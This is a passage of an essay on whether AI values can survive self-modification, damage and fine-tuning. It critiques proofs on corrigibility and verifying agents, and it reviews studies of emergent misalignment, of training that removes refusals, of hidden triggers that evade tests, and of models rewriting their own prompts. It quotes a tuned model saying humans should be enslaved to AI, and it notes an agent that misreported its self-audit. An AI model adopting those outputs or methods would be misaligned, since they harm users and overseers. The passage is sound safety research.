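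The 2026 version adds some protection against change from within. The caution head now has an auxiliary goal of keeping the agent's heads and weights the same, so the agent loses points if it changes them or gets a person to change them. This seems to conflict with corrigibility. If the agent reports a mistake in its own truthfulness head, people will probably correct the head, and the caution head would seem to penalise the agent for causing the change. The truthfulness head doesn't penalise the agent for staying silent, because silence isn't a lie.

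A corrigible agent can also do harm. In Nayebi's example, a task is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the supervisor approves everything. The assistant asks, gets approval and does the harmful task while remaining fully corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi adds two assumptions: the person switches the assistant off whenever that has the higher expected value, and shutting down at the start is worth at least 0. In a single round, this leaves reasonable room for error. If the task is worth g = 0.5 on average when nothing goes wrong, the expected benefit in the example is at least zero as long as ε is at most 0.5 / (1.5 × 3.2), or about 0.10.

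Over several rounds, the guarantee would apply only to an agent that gets the best possible result in every round and never errs. The condition for a benefit is useful only if g ≥ B, where g is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure and B is the highest utility the task can have. So g must equal B, and the formula for the permitted error then gives zero.

This probably reflects a loose step in the proof more than a deep obstacle. The proof compares the agent's results with those of shutting down immediately, and allows for shutting down to be worth as much as the best possible result. If the designers knew that shutting down was never worth more than 0, the same argument would leave some room for error whenever g > 0.

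### No test works for every agent

Everything so far assumes that the heads are still there. Someone who breaks into the system could overwrite them, and an inspector would then want to know whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every agent:

1. Suppose there were such a procedure, V, which always gives an answer.
2. Take any computer program P. Build an agent that runs P in the background and otherwise does nothing. If P ever finishes, the agent disables its off switch.
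3. This agent misbehaves at some point exactly when P finishes.
4. V could therefore tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it.

For example, P could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Most mathematicians expect no such number exists, but nobody has proved it, so we can't be certain whether this agent would ever touch its off switch.

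An inspector who keeps watching an agent will eventually see any misbehaviour, but no general procedure can confirm that an agent will never misbehave. Nayebi extends the result to inspectors who use existing methods of "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. Real computers have finite memory, so whether an agent will ever misbehave is decidable in principle, but a checker might have to go through far more states than is feasible.

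### A finite horizon needs a tolerance

Nayebi responds by asking only about the next H steps. He calls an agent safe over this horizon if its probability of misbehaving within H steps is exactly zero, and claims that a randomised test can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the agent or the length of the horizon.

This claim is very unlikely to be true as stated. Suppose an agent has a logical formula with 100 true-or-false variables. It sets each variable by tossing a coin, and disables its off switch if the formula comes out true. The risk that it disables the switch is zero if and only if no setting of the variables makes the formula true. Nobody knows an efficient way to check this for every formula, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one, even with randomness. If exactly one setting makes the formula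 true, the risk is about 1 in 10³⁰, and no feasible number of simulations would reveal it.

The test in Nayebi's original proof solves an easier problem. It runs many simulations to estimate how often the agent misbehaves, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimate is below 1/4. An agent that disables its off switch in one run out of ten would usually pass.

The result becomes sound if the inspector states a tolerance τ and only has to distinguish agents with no risk from agents with a risk of at least τ. By the rule of three, about 3/τ clean simulations are enough for 95% confidence. A tolerance of one in a thousand takes 3,000 simulations, and one in a million takes 3 million. Nayebi also wants to keep the agent's weights and its users' data private, so his test adds random noise to each result. With that noise and a privacy setting of 1, a tolerance of one in a thousand takes about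 22 million simulations instead of 3,000.

A short horizon also lets through an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi recommends repeated audits for this reason. But the risks tolerated in each audit period add up, as they do over a long series of changes to a mind. If the risk is one in a thousand per period, the chance of misbehaviour reaches 63% over 1,000 periods. The simulations must also resemble the real world closely enough that the agent behaves the same way in both.

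### Verifying the one agent somebody builds

A designer can reply that none of this matters much, because nobody needs a test that works for every agent. A designer has to verify only the agent they built, and they can build it so that a proof is possible. Nayebi's slides list restricting the class of agents as one of two ways forward, and describe specifying the five heads as a way to do this.

seL4 shows that this reply can succeed. No procedure can decide for every possible kernel whether it protects its memory, by much the same argument as for agents. The seL4 developers needed an answer for only one kernel, and they wrote it with the proof in mind. Even so, the original correctness proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Nobody has a comparable specification for a neural network with billions of learned weights, let alone a proof that the network meets it.

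The reply also weakens if the agent can change itself without limit, because the verified agent may then become the arbitrary agent of the halting-problem argument. The designers must therefore either check each new version or prove something that holds however the surroundings change. The kernel's integrity theorem is a proof of the second kind. With it, they could replace the whole planner and still know that nothing has overwritten the five heads and that the cooling can't go off until somebody presses the approval button. But suppose the new planner asks for permission to "service the fans", and the work would leave the vault warm for a month. The kernel will make the planner wait for an answer, but whether the person learns about the warm month depends on the caution and truthfulness heads, which rely on information from the world model.

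## Could a value be made to rebuild itself after damage?

A kernel protects a value by keeping other programs away from it. A designer could instead let changes reach the value and build the mind to restore the value after damage. Friendship seems to work roughly like this. Suppose a woman suffers a head injury and forgets that she resolved to stand by an old friend. She still remembers the winter he drove her to hospital every week, phones him on Sundays, and notices when he sounds low. She will probably be as loyal as before, and could eventually put the resolution into words again.

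If values are spread through the whole mind, as Benson-Tilsen pictures them, a core is hard to find, but a value could also survive damage to part of the mind.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), Ben Goertzel doubts that fixed barriers will hold in AI at or above the human level. He expects such a system to use its adaptable parts to work around its fixed ones. It could also ask, bribe or negotiate with people to change the fixed parts. He would rather give the system a goal of keeping its goals stable.

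### A goal about keeping goals

Goertzel's agent spends most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on a metagoal, which is a goal about its own goals. Let G(t) be the agent's goals at time t, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The metagoal tells the agent to modify itself so that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t − N))

where N is a fixed interval and c is less than 1. Each change of goals must be smaller than the last by at least the factor c.

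This limits the total change, but the agent's goals may still end up far from where they began, because the metagoal only slows the change and doesn't reverse it. Suppose the seed-bank agent at first cares only about viable seeds, which have a weight of 1, and then begins to care about full shelves too. The weight on viable seeds falls to 0.6, then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and it approaches 0.2. Each change is half the previous one, so the agent meets the condition with c = 0.6, yet it ends up caring mostly about full shelves.

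Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that such an agent settles down. Suppose a rule F always shrinks the distance between any two points to at most c times what it was, for some fixed c < 1. Then applying F repeatedly from any starting point moves ever closer to the same fixed point, which F leaves unchanged. For example, the rule "halve the number and add 1" approaches 2 both from 0 (1, 1.5, 1.75, ...) and from 10 (6, 4, 3, ...).

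In his argument, F maps one period's probability distribution over the agent's whole state, including its goals and memories, to the next period's. The fixed point is a distribution that F leaves unchanged. The goals may still fluctuate because the environment keeps disturbing them, but the fluctuations stay small.

Goertzel only sketches the proof, and the sketch has a gap. The metagoal compares an agent's goals with its own earlier goals, while the theorem requires any two possible states of the agent to become more alike. One copy of the agent could settle on viable seeds and another on full shelves, and the two would never get closer. If F were a contraction over all possible states, both copies would end up with the same goals wherever they started, which is not what a designer means by keeping a goal. Goertzel lists the existence of several resting points among the ways his argument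 could fail, but a designer who wants to preserve a goal would want several, so that the agent could stay near the goal it was given.

His list also includes a metagoal that has too little influence, rare but extreme events, and a distance measure that misses important differences. He hopes only to bias the system in the right direction, and doesn't claim an absolute guarantee.

The agent may also be able to modify the metagoal. Goertzel then requires changes to the metagoal to shrink by the factor c as well, and argues that this strengthens the case for convergence. But his analysis keeps c fixed, even though c is part of the metagoal. Suppose the agent raises c from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.95 and then to 1.025. Each change is half the size of the previous one, so the changes meet the condition, but the last one puts c above 1, and the metagoal then allows changes to grow.

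In a further version, the agent can also revise the distance measure d, judging each new measure by the old one. Goertzel analyses this case with a fixed "super-metric" that covers goals, metagoals and measures together. He does not prove that changes that get smaller by the agent's own measures also get smaller by the super-metric.

### Stored, stable and possessed goals

*Goals That Grow Back*, a July 2026 post by Goertzel, extends the idea to damage that an agent undergoes, as well as changes that it chooses. It begins by imagining that somebody deletes the sentence that states a mind's goal. Goertzel says that in most present AI systems nothing would bring the goal back, because it sits in a prompt or a reward function that someone could swap for its opposite. But a person who lost the explicit thought "be honest" would still notice deceptions, find evasion an effort and remember the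 harm that lies had done.

He distinguishes three grades of having a goal:

- A goal is **stored** if a sentence expressing it exists somewhere in the system.
- It is **stable** if the system's deliberate self-modifications are constrained so that they don't drift away from it.
- It is **possessed** if it is an attractor, a state to which the mind's own processes return after a disturbance. If somebody deletes the sentence, those processes must produce a roughly equivalent goal that again controls behaviour.

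To possess a goal, then, an agent must recover both the goal's wording and the goal's control over its behavior after damage. This doesn't require anything like a human mind. A script that restored the seed-bank agent's goal file from a backup every hour, and checked that the planner was using it, would pass the same test as long as nobody damaged the script or the backup. The interesting question is therefore how much damage, and which kinds, a possessed goal can survive.

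### A dial for the distance from secure possession

Goertzel imagines a dial that reads zero when the goal is fully integrated into the mind and in control, and rises as memories are lost or links to action break. The mind possesses the goal if normal operation turns the dial back down and damage turns it up only in proportion to the damage.

The post leaves the equations to a longer technical paper, but conditions like these have a standard form. Write V for the reading of the dial. Then

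average V after one period of normal operation ≤ V now − 1, until V reaches 0

V just after damage ≤ V just before + L · (amount of damage)

where L is a fixed number, the most harm that one unit of damage can do. A quantity that falls in this way is called a Lyapunov function. Engineers use such functions to prove that a system will settle down without working out the exact path it will take.

According to the post, the paper proves that a goal is possessed exactly when such a dial exists, and that the expected recovery time can serve as the dial. If the goal is expected to take ten days to recover, then after one day it should take nine more on average, so the expected recovery time meets the repair condition automatically. The repair condition therefore requires little more than that the goal recover in a finite time. To be useful in practice, the dial has to be readable before recovery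 ends, as a count of missing links would be.

The condition on damage is more demanding, but its strictness depends on how we measure damage. If we count the instructions changed, reversing the textbook agent's planner is about the smallest possible damage, yet it turns the agent against its own goal. The condition forbids such a large effect from so little damage. If we instead measure damage by its effect on the goal, the condition holds by definition and excludes nothing.

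### Repair against further change

Goertzel uses "gate" for the checkpoint that vets an agent's deliberate changes to itself, and "weave" for the web of memories and connections from which a value can regrow. He reports that neither is enough alone. Without a weave, forgetting and quiet tampering wear the value away at a steady rate, even if the gate is perfect. An agent with a perfect weave but no gate can still wreck the value by approving a single modification that is too large.

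When deliberate changes, damage and repair all happen together, the outcome depends on whether repair lowers the dial by more than the next round of change and damage raises it. Suppose repair halves the reading between changes and each change adds at most 0.1. If x is the reading just after one change, the reading just after the next is at most

x/2 + 0.1

This leaves x the same when x = 0.2. An agent that starts below 0.2 never goes above it, and one that starts at 1 falls to at most 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and so on towards 0.2. If repair instead removes only 0.05 each time, while each change adds the full 0.1, the reading rises by 0.05 per change without limit.

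| Reading just after change number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair halves the distance | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.175 | 0.1875 | 0.1998 | 0.2000 |
| Repair removes 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 5.05 |

The two agents have identical readings after the first two changes, so a short test could not distinguish them. They differ in whether repair speeds up as the damage grows. Repair that removes a fixed share of the distance always produces a ceiling, but the ceiling is high if repair is weak. If each repair removed only a tenth of the distance, the ceiling would be 1 instead of 0.2.

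But repair that depends on surviving memories may slow down when the agent needs it most. Suppose it halves the distance only while the reading is below 0.18, because too many memories are missing beyond that point. The first agent then passes 0.18 at the fourth change, and its reading rises by 0.1 with every change after that. A proof would have to show that the value can still recover at the ceiling.

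Goertzel wants the gate to compare repair with disruption before each change. It would approve a modification when the value is healthy and refuse the same modification while the agent is still recovering from earlier damage. Much of the problem then becomes scheduling. If repair halves the distance every day and the designers want it to stay at or below 0.2, daily changes may add up to 0.1 each. With three days between changes, the distance falls to an eighth of what it was, so each change may add up to 0.175.

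### Building the repair process

Goertzel plans to try this in OmegaClaw, his group's software for AI agents, which combines language models with a graph of stored knowledge. Each core value would get its own region of the graph, containing the value and everything the agent could rebuild it from. If the statement of the value were lost but the memories behind it survived, a repair rule would derive the statement again. If the statement remained but no longer affected decisions, another rule would reconnect it.

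The designers have to show that these rules eventually finish. The usual method is to find a measure of remaining work that every repair step reduces, which here is the dial. They also have to show that the rules rebuild the same value in whatever order they run. Suppose the seed-bank agent loses its definition of a viable seed. One rule could rebuild it from memories of seeds that sprouted, and another from memories of seeds that the dye coloured. The agent's goal would then depend on which rule ran first. The rules can conflict in only finitely many ways, so a program can check them all. Goertzel thinks a failed check would show that the agent never had one definite value. This may be the most useful part of the proposal, since the check could find an ambiguous goal before any damage occurs.

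Repair also competes for computing time with everything else the agent is doing. An attacker could destroy a value without altering it directly by depriving its repair process of computing time, so Goertzel wants the system to guarantee repair a minimum budget. Something must then protect the budget, the repair rules and the gate. His design still needs some of the shielding he hoped to avoid, but for these parts rather than the goal itself.

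### What anyone has measured

Goertzel proposes to copy an agent into a sandbox, damage the copy in controlled ways and plot recovery time against the amount of damage. Each value would get a "regenerative depth", a number for how much damage, and what kinds, it can recover from. Experimenters could leave some kinds of damage out when calculating the number, then check whether it predicts their effects.

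No one seems to have published such a measurement as of early October 2026. *Goals That Grow Back* describes the first one as still to come. In the follow-up post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel plans a wider set of tests for these agents, including one called SelfLab, but says his team does not have it yet. His statement that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals therefore rests on how their memory works, not on a recovery test.

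Biology offers precedents for rebuilding after damage, though they involve memories and bodies rather than goals. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022) describes flatworms that regrew from the tails of trained worms and kept what those worms had learned, even though they had to grow new brains. It also describes salamander limbs, which regrow from wherever they were cut and stop growing when the limb is complete.

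The closest thing to Goertzel's test comes from Lenia, a simulated world in which stable patterns move like small creatures. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), researchers blocked a small square at every point of four such creatures, one point at a time, and recorded how long each creature took to recover and how distorted it became. A creature could return to its usual form while heading in a new direction, because its form doesn't depend on its heading. Similarly, a value might seem to recover because the dial returned to zero, even though the agent's aim had changed in some respect that the dial doesn't measure.

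A system can also return to a stable state without aiming at anything. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can compensate for disturbances and maintain itself purely by restoring its earlier condition, without anticipating anything. So recovery tests have to check what the agent does in new situations as well as whether its old pattern has returned.

An agent may also fail to notice its own damage. In Goertzel's *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, an OmegaClaw agent named Max Botnick reports that it audited seven of its beliefs about itself and caught none of the inflated ones. A colleague then exposed some of them. The agent gives the number as five in one message and two in another, so this is weak evidence. Its explanation is plausible, though: each part of its memory looked consistent on its own, and the errors showed up only when someone compared the parts. Goertzel responded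 by adding scheduled comparisons between contexts to his mathematical model of honesty, to run whether or not the agent suspects a problem. A dial that counts missing links would need similar outside checks.

### When the old value was wrong

Suppose the engineers find that the seed-bank agent has been judging seeds by their colour. They correct the sentence in its file so that "viable" again means "able to sprout". But the agent has years of memories and habits built around the dye, and its repair rules treat the corrected sentence as damage and restore the old one.

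A reader of Goertzel's post objected that neither the dial nor the gate can distinguish damage from a justified correction, because the dial registers only movement away from the current attractor and the gate compares the size of a change with the capacity for repair. Another reader added that repairing one value might make others worse.

Goertzel recognises that persistence differs from goodness, and asks whether persistence might be "just stubbornness". He expects goals to change, as his own did. At 18 he thought he would never have children, and he now has five. He objects only to changes that happen by accident or without thought and supervision. That is a reasonable aim, but the gate he describes includes no way to judge whether a supervised change is right. He also doesn't assume that bad values will correct themselves. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build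 AGI Even FASTER*, he said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would converge on compassionate values even from a nasty start, and hadn't quite managed it.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) identifies a related problem, that an agent will protect its metagoals like any other goal. The paper proposes building the desired property into the architecture without making the agent value it. This would remove the agent's motive for resisting the engineers, but the repair rules would still restore the dye-based goal, because they run whether or not the agent wants them to.

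The engineers could pause the repair process, correct both the memories and the sentence, and register the result as the new state for the process to restore. They would need a secure way to do this, because anyone else who could do the same could replace the value, and the agent's own repair process would then preserve the replacement.

The remaining objection concerns untested kinds of damage. Goertzel's held-out tests would give some evidence, but only about kinds similar enough to those the experimenters thought of. A change of concepts is especially difficult. Goertzel requires every redesign to come with a map from the old structures to the new ones, which the repair rules use to reattach the value. If the map translates "viable seed" as "coloured seed", the rules will reconnect every link, the dial will read zero, and the agent will go on dyeing dead seeds.

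## Do the values of present language models survive changes around them?

Goertzel's recovery tests are still planned, but researchers have already changed language models in several other ways and checked how they behaved afterwards. These models have no file like the seed-bank agent's U. Training shapes how they treat people by adjusting the same weights that hold their knowledge and skills. In these experiments, a model's "values" are therefore patterns in its behaviour, such as telling the truth or refusing to help with violence.

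### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's summary, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the tuned model said that humans should be enslaved to AI. It is as if teaching the seed-bank agent to falsify its electricity bills also made it stop caring whether the seeds lived.

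Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment and also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba Cloud. In one control, the training data had similar insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This training didn't have the same broad effect, so the code alone can't explain emergent misalignment.

Other teams have since produced emergent misalignment with bad advice, with reinforcement learning, and with data in which every example looks harmless. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared many such cases by fine-tuning eight open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on each of 13 datasets, with the same training settings. They tested each model before and after fine-tuning on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including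 deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out prompts on the subject the model had trained on, and they measured general ability separately so that a model that had only become less competent would not count as misaligned.

For 12 of the datasets, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no increase in misalignment. They received the same amount of training as the other models, so the increase in those models came from what they learned and not simply from further training.

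Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work that noticed the same thing. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice tended to recommend harmful things directly. A single score can therefore reveal misalignment without identifying which value failed.

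### Do the replications agree?

Emergent misalignment is real, but studies disagree about how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It also reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect. Domingues and colleagues, however, cite studies that found the effect in models of many sizes.

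Differences in measurement may explain part of this. Many studies use fewer than ten test questions and have another language model score the answers. The same answers can produce considerably different results if the judging model or the cutoff score for misalignment changes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to make a misaligned model behave well again almost at once. With the lengths evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

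These disagreements matter for estimating how often a company that fine-tunes a model will run into trouble, but they matter less for the claim that a model is robust to all fine-tuning, because a single genuine case refutes it. In the ten models without consistent misalignment, robustness was observed but not proven.

### Were the old values still there?

There are several competing explanations for why narrow training spreads. One is that the model already contains a representation of a badly behaved character, learned from its training text, and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes this view. Another is that the model picks up the intention behind the examples, which would fit Betley's control with the computer security class. A third attributes the spread to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues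 say that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because each rests on different models, data and training methods.

Some findings suggest that fine-tuning uses structure already in the model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted activations in overlapping ways for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text. Three of the five locations it ranked highest for misalignment recurred in every fine-tuned version.

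If the model could already represent both good and bad conduct, fine-tuning might change which of them governs its answers without erasing the other. In the first section's terms, the value would still be stored but would no longer control the model's answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that most explanations of this kind rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. It instead considers whether the spread is surprising from the original model's point of view, and its title implies that it is not.

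*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers extracted a direction for honesty from the original model's activations. After fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, they pushed its activations along that direction by two different methods.

| | Original model | After fine-tuning | Steered, method 1 | Steered, method 2 |
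|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers (%) | 0.0 | 40.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 |
| Average alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 | 60.9 | 60.6 |
| Honesty score (%) | 56.3 | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

The old direction still worked, so fine-tuning had apparently not changed what it represented. Steering with it made the model more honest than it had ever been, but more than half of the misaligned answers remained. Steering therefore seems to have strengthened one of the old values from outside more than it restored them all. The result also shows that honesty can improve while the rest of a model's conduct remains bad, which is a problem for using one direction as the whole value core.

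### Repairs and where the misalignment goes

Of these studies, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports the most encouraging results on prevention. Models usually mastered the new task before they became misaligned, so stopping the training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. A lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights at each step) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance, which makes it an option when customers can't inspect intermediate versions of a model.

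Zhang and colleagues had less success with a related approach, varying the learning schedule on one narrow task. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well. The two results may be compatible, since a model whose training stops early has also learned a little less of the task.

It is harder to tell whether a repair has removed the misalignment or only hidden it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites tests of three repairs that developers use. All three made misaligned answers less common, but some of those that remained now appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. The paper also cites an appendix of the 12-model study, where early stopping removed the misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another.

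A model with a hidden trigger can pass the standard tests. In all of these cases, the people training the model made the repairs. None of the experiments showed a value rebuilding itself in the way Goertzel hopes for.

### Safeguards meant to survive further training

Emergent misalignment happens by accident. Further training can also weaken a model's refusals, sometimes intentionally. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that a very small amount of harmful training data can remove most of a model's refusals while leaving its general abilities intact. So a company that tests only how well its fine-tuned model does its job would not notice the loss.

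Harmless training can have a similar effect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined a safeguard called Deep Alignment, which trains a model to stop even when it is partway through a harmful answer. After 50 steps of training on ordinary instructions, the refusal rate in one test of this ability fell from 90% to 10%. Changes that involve no training may also be enough. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists hardware faults, random noise in the weights, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

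*Any-Depth Alignment* also contains some of the clearest evidence that a model can still represent harmfulness without acting on it. Even after training on harmful data, when the model's refusals seemed to be gone, a classifier could still detect a strong safety signal in its activations. The proposed safeguard uses this signal to make the model refuse again.

Newer defences try to make the refusals themselves harder to remove. The loss measures how badly a model fits its training examples, and training adjusts the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the loss on harmful examples is nearly flat around the model's present weights, training on those examples changes the model little. *Antibody* (2026) tries to create such a flat region before anyone else can train the model. Vaccine-Booster, the defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), also weakens the slopes, and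 it deliberately disturbs the model's internal representations so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbances. Its designers don't need to see the data that customers will use later. A value core should have the same aim, since nobody can list in advance everything a mind will learn.

Defences like these have only been tested against some training runs, though, and a later run might break them. A certified bound would rule this out for a stated set of changes. Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019 to protect image classifiers against altered inputs, can provide such a bound. In 2022, Arpit Bansal and colleagues applied smoothing to a network's weights to certify that a hidden watermark would survive any change to the weights up to a certain distance.

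The same mathematics could apply to refusals. Take a fixed list of harmful requests, and let F(w) be the average share that a model with weights w refuses when we add random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. If further training then moves the weights by a total distance of at most r,

F(new weights) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(w)) − r/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the noisy model refuses 99% of the requests at first, it will still refuse at least 91% after any change with r = σ, and at least 63% after any change with r = 2σ. It doesn't matter what data produced the change.

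This would be a theorem about a class of changes, but the class is tiny. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise moves the weights by a distance of about 84,000σ, so the model would have to keep working under random disturbances about 40,000 times larger than the largest change in this example. If noise in the weights already weakens the model's refusals, F(w) will be low to begin with. The bound also covers only the requests on the list, and only a model run with the noise added.

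### A separate module for values

Instead of making refusals harder to train away, a designer could keep the values out of the main model altogether. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, do this with the Stable Value Guidance Transformer, or SVGT, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that values inside an ordinary language model are fragile because every layer keeps reshaping the activations that represent them. Their system leaves the main model, or backbone, frozen and adds a small module beside it. The module works as follows:

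1. It takes the backbone's hidden states from a middle or late layer, such as layer 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B.
2. An encoder turns them into a point z in a separate "value space" with 128 to 256 dimensions. One part of the encoder looks for signs of harm that don't depend on context. Another compares the text so far with the user's prompt, since the same sentence may be harmless after one question and dangerous after another.
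3. A classifier called the discriminator scores how risky z is, and the module calculates which direction in the value space would lower the risk.
4. A further component turns this correction into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens". These are artificial entries that the module places after the prompt, where the backbone's later layers can attend to them as if they were part of the text.
5. The module updates the bridge tokens every five steps while the model writes its answer.

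Chen and colleagues trained a separate module for each of four backbones. The first two results columns below show the Harmful Score on two sets of prompts, and the last shows how often attacks from HarmBench, a standard test, succeeded.

| Backbone | WildGuard | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.4 → 2.7 (−89%) | 35.9 → 19.9 (−45%) | 68.7% → 14.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26.8 → 6.2 (−77%) | 59.9 → 28.0 (−53%) | 70.3% → 19.4% |
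| Llama-3.2-3B | 29.7 → 7.8 (−74%) | 59.0 → 28.6 (−52%) | 67.0% → 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8 → 6.6 (−72%) | 50.9 → 13.4 (−74%) | 77.2% → 17.2% |

The paper's headline claim is that SVGT "generally" reduces harmful scores by over 70%. The reduction exceeds 70% for all four backbones on WildGuard but for only one on BeaverTails. The module's own discriminator calculates these scores, and Chen and colleagues trained the module to lower them, so a low score partly measures how well that training worked.

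The HarmBench results are more convincing because an independent classifier judged them. On a sample of 100 attacks on the Llama model, four judges put the success rate at 63–67% without the module and 19–21% with it. The reported refusal rates are less reliable because the software counts phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals. For example, when asked how to destroy a historical artefact, GPT-2 replied "I cannot recommend it enough", and the software counted this as a refusal.

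The Llama model took 52–65% longer to answer. The other drawbacks were modest: it lost two percentage points on a test of general knowledge and three on school mathematics, and it refused slightly more harmless questions.

The value space is less stable than the system's name suggests, and Chen and colleagues themselves say that it is not invariant. They tested the encoder on conversations from a source it had not trained on, measuring the probability that it would rate a random harmful text as riskier than a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. The encoder's result fell from 0.96 on familiar data to 0.79 on the new source. It still did clearly better than simpler classifiers that used the same hidden states, which fell from around 0.9 to below 0.6.

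These tests changed the prompts but never the backbone. Chen and colleagues report no test in which they altered the backbone after training the module and then used the two together. Success on four backbones doesn't show that a module would still work after such a change, because each backbone had a module made for it.

There is good reason to expect the module to fail if the backbone changes, because it depends on the backbone both for the hidden states it takes in and for later layers that respond to the bridge tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on unrelated prompts. After such a shift, the module might apply the same standard to hidden states whose meaning has changed, much like the isolated core in the kernel example that relied on a faulty world model. But the classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment* still detected harm after its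 backbone had changed, so failure isn't certain. Someone could test this with fairly little effort by fine-tuning the Llama backbone on something harmless, leaving the module unchanged, and repeating the HarmBench test.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In the experiments so far, people made the changes. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could draft a new one, try it out in test conversations and then either adopt it or declare that it had finished. Each adopted version became the starting point for the next.

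He tested six models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Grok-4 and Gemini-3 Pro. Each model ran three times in each of three modes, for a total of 54 runs. The models had no assigned goal in the first mode. In the second, their goal was to make themselves happier, and in the third it was to make themselves better, however they interpreted that.

Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, which included it in only four. No model wrote itself a value in favour of deception, manipulation or gaining power. The three shared values usually appeared in the first prompt a model wrote. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to see whether it would ever stop, and all three values were still there after 101 versions.

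The wording was much less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model dropped at least one of four groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that it had used earlier. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's answers. Probably the values came from the model's training, or from hidden instructions that its provider adds, and the model wrote them down again whenever it had the chance. This resembles the first half of Goertzel's test for a possessed goal, which is recovering the wording. Stroganov didn't test the second half, which is recovering control of behaviour.

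He acknowledges that the study measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Three runs per condition are also too few for firm conclusions. The models could edit only their prompts, so their weights stayed the same. If the models' values are in their weights, the experiment changed only a description of the value core, not the core itself. In that case, it is much less surprising that honesty persisted across 101 versions.

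One result does concern behaviour, and it suggests that models may not meet an assumption of the theorem about realistic agents, that an agent knows what each modification will do. Stroganov took prompt changes that the models had adopted as improvements and generated answers with the prompt from before and after each change. Running on the older prompt, the model then compared the answers without knowing which prompt had produced which. The older version of GPT-5.1 preferred its own answers in 8 of 18 comparisons and its successor's in only 3. The older version of GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. Both models had approved changes that did not count as improvements even by the standard of the version that approved them. The models wrote 631 notes explaining or evaluating their changes in this mode, and none of the notes mentioned that a difference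 in a single test might be due to chance.

These comparisons were about the quality of answers, not values. The six models also date from 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may judge themselves better. But a model that can't tell whether a change makes its answers worse may also miss a small change in its aims.

### What this means for a learned core

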